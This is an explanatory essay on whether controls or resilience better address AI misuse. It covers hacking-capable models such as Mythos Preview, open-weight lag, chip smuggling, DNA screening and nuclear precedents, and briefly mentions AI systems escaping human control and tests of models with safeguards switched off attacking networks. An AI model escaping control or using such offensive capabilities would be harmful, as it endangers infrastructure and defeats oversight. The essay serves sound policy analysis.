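DNA screening and chip locks help only while a dangerous ability stays scarce. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, doubts that governments can keep AI's dangerous abilities scarce for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions. But she thinks strict and indefinite limits on access would damage freedom and fail anyway. She would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harmful use of a technology that has already spread.

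### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner's argument starts from two trends: each new leading AI model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching an older model falls quickly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs always fell at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six.

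A policy with a *frontier target* covers the most advanced systems of the day, whatever they can do. These systems need enormous clusters of chips, so officials have only a few developers to watch. A policy with a *fixed-capability target* covers every system that can do a particular thing, such as help a novice hack the power grid. More and more people can build or run such a system. Toner's main example of a fixed-capability target is the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

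She illustrates the difficulty by imagining that a small bomb took less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first, inspectors would only need to track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would intrude on more people and stop fewer bombs. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but Toner says that AI often does. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Her imaginary world ends up close to Bostrom's "easy nukes", but slowly enough for people to prepare.

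Toner exempts policies that target the frontier from her criticism. Export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they could limit how many developers can assemble hundreds of thousands. She also sees some promise in building checks into chips to verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. She does not claim that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. People have long adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Her argument therefore does not refute most of Buterin's and MIRI's case, because they mainly fear superintelligence.

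### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between when people learn that a capability is coming and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies then know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, so they could train the operators of power and water systems, put the newest AI into common security software, develop broad vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these ideas only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

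One way to lengthen a buffer is to delay wide availability. Toner supports limited delays, including the usual practice of keeping the leading models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. The Chinese company Moonshot went a little further in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. But it still did better than its predecessor, so the measures can have added only a little time.

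The other way is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Forecasting has been difficult even for specialists. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the next models substantially exceeded that trend.

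### Why restrictions might have to keep growing

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, also favour resilience, but they are more worried about the growth of government power. They wrote a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable risks justify "extraordinary" government action. Thompson did not define the term, so they proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

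- It is precautionary, because it restricts people on the basis of harms that have not yet happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure can have these features to different degrees. The more of them it has, and the more strongly, the more justification it needs. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips a modest intervention.

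Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and a society that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more. They also expect the restrictions to escalate, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rival states can match the leading models within months. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to models on companies' own servers, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where the restrictions would stop. They also fear that each new digital technology would bring demands for the same restrictions, so the government's powers would become permanent.

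Their historical examples only partly support this. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet, but the law that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also gave up most of its early controls on encryption. Their example of lasting growth is FBI surveillance, which expanded after terrorists began using dynamite. More recent events fit their fears better. In June 2026 the US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models through an export control directive, a measure with all three marks.

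Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect resilience because it needs many people to act together. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and warnings have to reach hospitals and schools. The US government is bad at such coordination after decades of adding procedures and opportunities to veto. A president acting alone can restrict a company, and doing so is morally satisfying because the burden falls on whoever created the risk. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) gives an example of slow preparation. Leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, while infighting in Washington slowed the preparations.

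This explanation is also a problem for their proposal, because if the government cannot organise resilience, a blunt restriction may be the only protection it can deliver in time. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that improving ordinary policymaking would help with every future technology as well as this one. That is a good reason to start early, but it does not help a government that faces an attack next year.

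### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to look for resilience measures. They divide the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on AI act on the first two stages. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three. One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure:

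- *Avoidance* makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt. Governments could agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists together, and get better at detecting intruders before they strike.
- *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Operators could use AI to find and fix flaws in their software, and warn one another about attacks.
- *Remedy* limits the damage from a successful attack. Hospitals could install backup power, and cities could practise restarting the electricity grid.

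Several mediocre measures can together provide good protection. If avoidance halved the number of attacks, defence stopped half of the rest and remedies halved the damage from each successful attack, the expected harm would fall by seven-eighths. This assumes that the measures fail independently. A flaw in software that both the grid and the hospitals use could defeat two of them at once.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies and is far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, but they don't estimate what it would cost everyone else. Resilience measures can also affect freedom. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could counter AI-generated election propaganda by requiring new users to prove that they are human, which might make it harder to post anonymously. They present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI.

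### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put something close to Toner's plan into practice in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published at the launch on 7 April, explains that such abilities would soon spread and that defenders needed to act first. By then the model had helped to fix a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

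Organisations that controlled their own code could act quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That number comes from a survey of some partners and is not a count of flaws fixed.

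Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned this software and sent reports to the maintainers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives the totals for November.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
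|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

Seven months after the launch, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. They had produced 532 patches since May, a little over three a day. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 flaws would take nearly four years. Even patched flaws may remain open on many machines, because users have to install the new version.

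The dashboard may miss some fixes, and many of the reports matter less than the totals suggest. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity calls the results a staggering failure and counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's more detailed public ledger. He reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated another six as low severity. In an early set of 27 flaws with official identifiers, Mythos Preview rated eight as critical, but only one kept that rating after review. Garrity counted 442 officially catalogued flaws he could credit to Anthropic, and attackers had used only two of them. The flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed the useful ones first.

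There were too few people to check the reports and write the patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Security messages to the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In July, three months into the buffer, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to build a central clearinghouse for such reports. A clearinghouse with paid staff would have been far more useful if it had existed in April.

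Anthropic's lead over other companies was short. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that by 30 April, 23 days after the launch of Mythos Preview, AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly as capable. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview.

Defenders had longer before attackers could download a similar model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trailed the leaders by four to seven months, which suggests that an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August, but at first only trusted partners could use it. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,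 researchers say* (2026) reports that by late October, researchers had found that the model could complete three of 13 complex attacks at least once. That was a record for an openly available model, though still behind the leaders. The useful head start was therefore probably somewhat more than half a year.

Most defenders spent much of that time without access. The first group included few organisations from power, water or healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more would join, many of them from these sectors. But the same post estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so the 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic did not let a wider range of security teams, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers apply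 for access to its Mythos models until October. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and worry most about schools, hospitals and small government agencies that cannot defend themselves. A hospital may benefit when its software suppliers fix their products, but someone still has to install the updates.

### Harms that a society cannot absorb

Resilience works best when people can recover from a failure. If defences stop 90% of attacks and 20 groups each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. A society could survive one successful attack on a power grid and learn from it, but it might not survive one release of a pathogen that could kill billions. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some harms could become permanent if nobody contains them quickly, and Toner accepts that adaptation may not prevent a catastrophe.

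Early detection, protective equipment and quick vaccines would still reduce the number of people that one release of such a pathogen could kill. But these take longer to provide than a software patch, which costs almost nothing to copy once someone has written it. Biological threats therefore need a longer buffer, and Toner thought that one had already begun. OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

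Fast progress could also leave too little time to adapt. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that by 1 December two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run. Software maintainers had not yet dealt with most of the flaws that Anthropic's models had reported to them, and attackers may soon have far more capable tools.

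Toner concedes much of this. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and a risk of losing control of AI, she does not "particularly like our chances". Even a single threat might leave too short a buffer or require changes that are too hard to make. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open-weight models much better at hacking, which might leave no buffer at all because nobody can recall the copies. She still thinks effort is better spent making the most of each buffer than restricting access.

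Her reasoning holds against indefinite limits on a fixed capability, which would also be hard to maintain if progress were fast. It is less persuasive against a temporary slowdown at the frontier, which she exempts from her criticism. A pause like Buterin's would delay new capabilities and their later spread, giving defenders more time to deal with known threats. People most worried about short buffers therefore have reason to support both adaptation and the ability to pause in an emergency.

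### Common ground on DNA screening

Toner gives DNA screening as an example of adaptation, and Kapoor and Narayanan also want better screening. An attacker with AI's help would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can guard against attacks at those points without controlling AI. In Bernardi and colleagues' framework, screening is a form of avoidance because it denies the attacker a necessary input. Screening restricts access to DNA as a way of adapting to the spread of AI. It would also help against an attacker who never used AI.

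Mandatory DNA screening has two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks. It is precautionary, since the attack it guards against has no known precedent, and it burdens suppliers and researchers who have done nothing wrong. A law passed by Congress would avoid the third mark. Their support for screening shows that they accept some precautionary restrictions if the burden is small and the check does not have to expand every year. Whether DNA screening can stay that limited depends on how long attackers need commercial suppliers.

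The dispute over AI may also be narrower than it looks. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders time to prepare. She supports that, but objects to permanent restrictions and to advocates talking about terrorists when their main worry is losing control of AI.

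## Whether chokepoints last long enough to be worth controlling

Toner's case against permanent restrictions depends on a prediction that the inputs governments control today will be cheap and common within a few years. Similar predictions about nuclear weapons since the 1960s have mostly been wrong, but for AI models the prediction has held up well so far. Synthetic DNA is somewhere in between, and advocates of screening have recently become a little less confident about it.

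### Five tests of durability

Five properties largely decide how long a chokepoint lasts:

- *Physical scarcity.* The input is rare, or making it takes a large and difficult industrial process. A computer file fails this test.
- *Few suppliers.* Inspectors can watch ten factories, but not ten thousand.
- *No substitutes.* Nobody can get the same result by another route.
- *Slow technical change.* Rules written today will still fit the technology in ten years.
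- *Detectability.* Anyone who makes or hoards the input in secret is likely to give themselves away, for example through a huge building or heavy use of electricity.

In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon expects AI and microbiology to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because they are harder to detect. Laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier, and states have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He is right about a laboratory or a single server, but less so about the data centres where companies train leading AI models. The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to the research group Epoch AI (2026).

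AI has two separate chokepoints, the chips and the finished models, and they do very differently on these tests.

| Test | Nuclear material | Synthetic DNA | Advanced AI chips | Trained AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scarcity | Strong | Weak | Strong | None |
| Few suppliers | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Strong until someone publishes a similar model |
| No substitutes | Strong | Weakening | Weakening as training gets more efficient | Weak |
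| Slow technical change | Fairly strong | Weak | Weak | Very weak |
| Detectability | Strong for reactors, moderate for centrifuges | Good for orders, poor for machines in private laboratories | Good for large data centres, poor for small clusters | Very poor |

### The nuclear record

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Four states had tested a bomb by then. Today nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

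Kennedy made his forecast while arguing for a test ban, so he had a reason to make the alternative sound bad, and the forecast is not a neutral baseline. But even his lowest figure for the 1970s is well above the number of nuclear-armed states half a century later.

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan showed how far a determined buyer could get despite the controls. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, and he took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. A centrifuge plant needs thousands of precise parts, many of which also have ordinary industrial uses. Export rules at the time dealt mainly with complete nuclear equipment, so Pakistan could buy many of the parts from European firms. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through trading companies and workshops in several countries. In October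 2003 American and European officials diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

By then Libya had spent years and tens of millions of dollars and still had no working enrichment plant. The network could sell designs and components, but not the industrial skill needed to run thousands of centrifuges together. Pakistan had that skill and built a bomb. The controls therefore slowed Pakistan, and they probably held Libya back much more because it lacked that skill.

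Centrifuges also made uranium enrichment harder to detect. The older method, gaseous diffusion, required some of the largest industrial buildings in the world and enormous amounts of power. A centrifuge hall can fit inside an ordinary-looking building or under a mountain. Outsiders revealed Iran's plants at Natanz in 2002 and Fordow in 2009, both after construction had begun.

A shortage of technology or material cannot explain why Japan has no nuclear weapons. Japan can enrich uranium and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, and a single weapon takes less than 10 kilograms. Roughly thirty countries have run an enrichment or reprocessing plant, some only on a small experimental scale, and most never built a weapon. South Korea and Taiwan started secret weapons programmes but dropped them under pressure from the United States, their protector. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably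 helped too, though its effect is hard to isolate because the states that signed most readily were often those that had already decided against a bomb.

Alliances and treaties seem to account for most of the nuclear restraint among rich states, while scarcity better explains why poor states struggled to build nuclear weapons and why no terrorist group has ever had one. This makes the nuclear record a less encouraging precedent for biology. DNA screening is meant to stop individuals and small groups, who have no alliances to lose and sign no treaties. That leaves only scarcity to restrain them, and DNA is much less scarce than uranium.

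### How DNA screening is eroding

By November 2026, five months after Sentinel's staff published their DNA strategy, Monrad and colleagues were reporting that technical advances had forced changes to it. They still expect screening to work but name several ways it is getting weaker.

Scientists have become better at assembling whole genomes from short pieces of DNA, so screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough. AI tools also make it easier to work with sequences that no hazard list contains, and AI agents can do more of the work themselves. Monrad and colleagues think many current screening methods may be inadequate without further patches.

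Benchtop synthesizers could eventually take some customers away from commercial suppliers altogether. When IFP published *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), the best machine on sale made strands of up to 120 letters and cost $292,000, so it was little help to anyone who wanted a whole genome. IFP worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to estimate when that would change:

- A machine that makes 5,000 letters at a time would appear around September 2028, with even odds of a date between August 2027 and May 2030.
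- A machine that makes 10,000 letters would follow around July 2030.
- In 2030 the cheapest 5,000-letter machine would cost about $190,000, and manufacturers would have sold only about 54 of them worldwide.

The sales figure is the most reassuring of these. Officials could track 54 expensive machines far more easily than every laboratory that orders DNA. Commercial suppliers already sell DNA close to cost, and sometimes below it, so most laboratories have little reason to buy a machine. But the forecasts date from December 2024, before AI sped up research as much as it does now, and their ranges were already wide.

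Suppliers and standards bodies are responding. In 2024 the only binding rules on benchtop machines were export controls, which applied to machines designed to make sequences longer than 1,500 letters and did not cover domestic sales. NSTM-6 goes further, with a 50-letter threshold and checks on benchtop jobs. A machine with no internet connection can still get permission for a job. IFP describes a process in which the laboratory sends the order to a central server, receives a signed certificate and carries it to the machine on a hardware token. SecureDNA has already done this. Developers are also working on software that can judge shorter fragments and recognise hazards that AI has altered.

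Screening for shorter pieces of DNA helps only up to a point, because shorter sequences occur more often in harmless organisms, and below some length a match means almost nothing. Suppliers would then have to rely on checking customers, which costs more and reveals more about them. Monrad and colleagues also say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. This is surprising, since the field has known about the gap for years and it would be cheap to fix.

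### How quickly open models catch up

A company that keeps its best model private creates a chokepoint that lasts until someone publishes the parameters of an equally good one. The latest measurement of this lag is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the scores of open-weight models on a common index and found when a public closed model had first reached the same level. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open releases since 2024 had trailed by two to six months at launch.

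Other measurements of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

The lag is longer for hacking, which matters more to anyone worried about misuse. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026. UK AISI's summer estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. The measured lag also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests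 but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the true lag in general ability.

An attacker who has a model's parameters also needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses 64 or more AI chips. The best open models that fit on a single server score well below it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A lone attacker with a home computer may therefore be a year behind, while one who can rent a few servers is three to seven months behind. Raschka also notes that the leading companies may reach each score privately before release, which would give them, but not other defenders, a longer lead than the published figures show.

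### How quickly the cost of a capability falls

Controls on computing power last longer than controls on access to a model, but they also weaken as the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Barnett cites estimates that this amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, which the author admits is rough, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

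Chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that their performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough idea of how long it would take for a training run that costs $100 million today to cost $100,000:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Yearly fall in cost, including cheaper chips | Time to fall from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 6.3 years |
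| 10 times | 15 times | 2.6 years |
| 50 times | 75 times | 1.6 years |

A government that set a threshold today might therefore have from about 18 months to six years before a small group could afford to do the same training, a range too wide to plan around. The estimates are weak because companies seldom publish how much computing they use, and because benchmarks stop being useful before anyone can follow a trend for long.

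The faster figures may overstate what a small group could do. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at a very small scale, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computation. If many improvements work like this, most of the benefit goes to whoever already has a large cluster. But the experiments were so small that applying their results to real models means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Much of the measured progress may also come from better training data, including text written by stronger models, and a small group could use that data too.

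Running a trained model of a given capability is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites price falls by factors of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. But *The Price of Progress* also found that the newest models were becoming 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year, which supports Toner's distinction between frontier and fixed-capability targets.

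The supply of new chips is the part of AI that most resembles uranium. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end chips, and that a handful of suppliers control the memory and lithography machines they need. New manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

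Controlling chips restricts the training of AI models much more than their use. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. He also considers a failure of chip monitoring reversible, the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse, and an algorithmic advance or a published model almost impossible to take back.

### Smuggled chips

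Scarce goods attract smugglers. In one of the first detailed estimates for AI chips, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025).

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) updated this in April. It estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

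Epoch AI estimated how many chips had been smuggled into China in two ways. The first added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each was likely to sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Both calculations use some of the same news reports, and the dealer model borrows from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts anywhere between 10% and 80%. The available evidence doesn't narrow that range much.

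Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although customs figures can disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that he blamed a very complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell the finished machines to data centres and cloud companies. Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip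 smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he also said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for smuggling. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of its inspections were blocked. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

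Huang's testimony confirms that smuggling happens, but he gave no total, so it does not help to choose between the estimates. His explanation also deserves some scepticism, because a company that may face penalties has an interest in describing its supply chain as too complicated to follow. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* notes that his prepared testimony promoted Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect diversion. After Nvidia's general counsel testified in private, Representative Brian Mast said the company probably had the controls of a firm that makes chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). If so, much of the leakage came from weak enforcement, which governments and companies can improve.

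The estimates suggest that export controls have slowed China without stopping it. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and only about 10% to China, despite smuggling. Leaks would do much more damage to an emergency pause. Buterin's version would leave as little as 1% of the world's computing power running, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is three times that. Unless China found and declared the smuggled chips, they could provide more computing power than everything the pause legally left running.

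### What a delay is worth

A control only has to last until something better is ready, so the controls described here can be worth having even though almost all of them will probably fail at some point.

Suppose a dangerous capability is about to spread, and a defence against it takes three years to build. Until the defence is ready, there is a 10% chance each year of an attack that does $50 billion of damage, so the expected loss is $5 billion a year. Afterwards the chance falls to 2% and the expected loss to $1 billion a year. A control could delay the spread by two years, at a cost of $1 billion a year, including the benefits lost. These numbers are invented to illustrate the logic over five years.

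| | Years 1–2 | Year 3 | Years 4–5 | Expected loss | With cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control, work on the defence starts now | $10bn | $5bn | $2bn | $17bn | $17bn |
| Two-year control, work starts now | $0 | $5bn | $2bn | $7bn | $9bn |
| Two-year control, work starts when it fails | $0 | $5bn | $10bn | $15bn | $17bn |

The control fails a year before the defence is ready, but it still saves $8 billion if people work on the defence while the control holds. It cuts the chance of at least one attack before the defence is ready from 27% to 10%. If they start on the defence only after the control fails, the control saves nothing after costs. A government that pays for a restriction but not for the defence behind it therefore wastes most of its money.

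The example also shows when to end the control. A third year would cost $1 billion and prevent another $5 billion in expected losses. A fourth year would prevent only $1 billion in losses, because the defence would already be in place, so it would just break even. If the control became more intrusive each year, as Toner expects for AI, it would be better to end it after the third year.

The delay gained by controlling a chokepoint is often much shorter than the time defenders need. Open-weight models trail the frontier by six or seven months on hacking, while open-source maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by November. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. A six-month delay is still useful, but it would be more useful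 if patches came faster.

### What would settle the question

For nuclear weapons, the most informative event would be a rich ally losing faith in American protection. If South Korea built a bomb within a few years while export controls stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the alliance, more than the controls, had kept it from building one earlier. If a terrorist group or a poor state secretly enriched uranium with parts it had bought, scarcity would no longer offer much protection.

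The date and price of the first benchtop machine that can make DNA 5,000 letters long would show whether the 2024 forecasts were too cautious, and independent testers could check whether its screening lock works. NIST could also repeat its monthly supplier tests using shorter fragments and AI-altered hazards. The chokepoint would look durable if suppliers still caught more than 95% of these without a large rise in false alarms. If they could not, money for screening would be better spent on checking customers or detecting outbreaks.

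For AI, the easiest indicator to watch is how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the lag stays at three to seven months after location checks spread and smuggling falls, chip controls are doing little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. If it grows to a year or more, the controls are probably working. Companies could narrow the estimates of how fast training costs are falling by repeating old training runs with new methods at large scale, which nobody has done publicly. Nvidia could settle much of the argument about smuggling by comparing the chips it has sold with those that report a location, and publishing how many are missing.

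## What past and present controls have cost

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much wealth and freedom people lose because of the control. Governments have rarely measured these losses, and most of the useful evidence comes from a few older cases. The United States has restricted encryption exports, methamphetamine ingredients and research on dangerous pathogens, and international inspectors have checked nuclear material for decades.

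### Research on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria using a false letterhead. No law stopped him from owning them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called "select agents", and requiring laboratories to register before shipping or receiving them. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed or used a select agent. The government now inspects these laboratories and vets everyone with access to the agents. By the end of 2012 the programme covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

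Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tried to measure how this affected research. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, both select agents, and compared the totals with American research funding. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules do not cover. The last two columns are calculated from the averages in Morse (2015), *Pathogen Security*.

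| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

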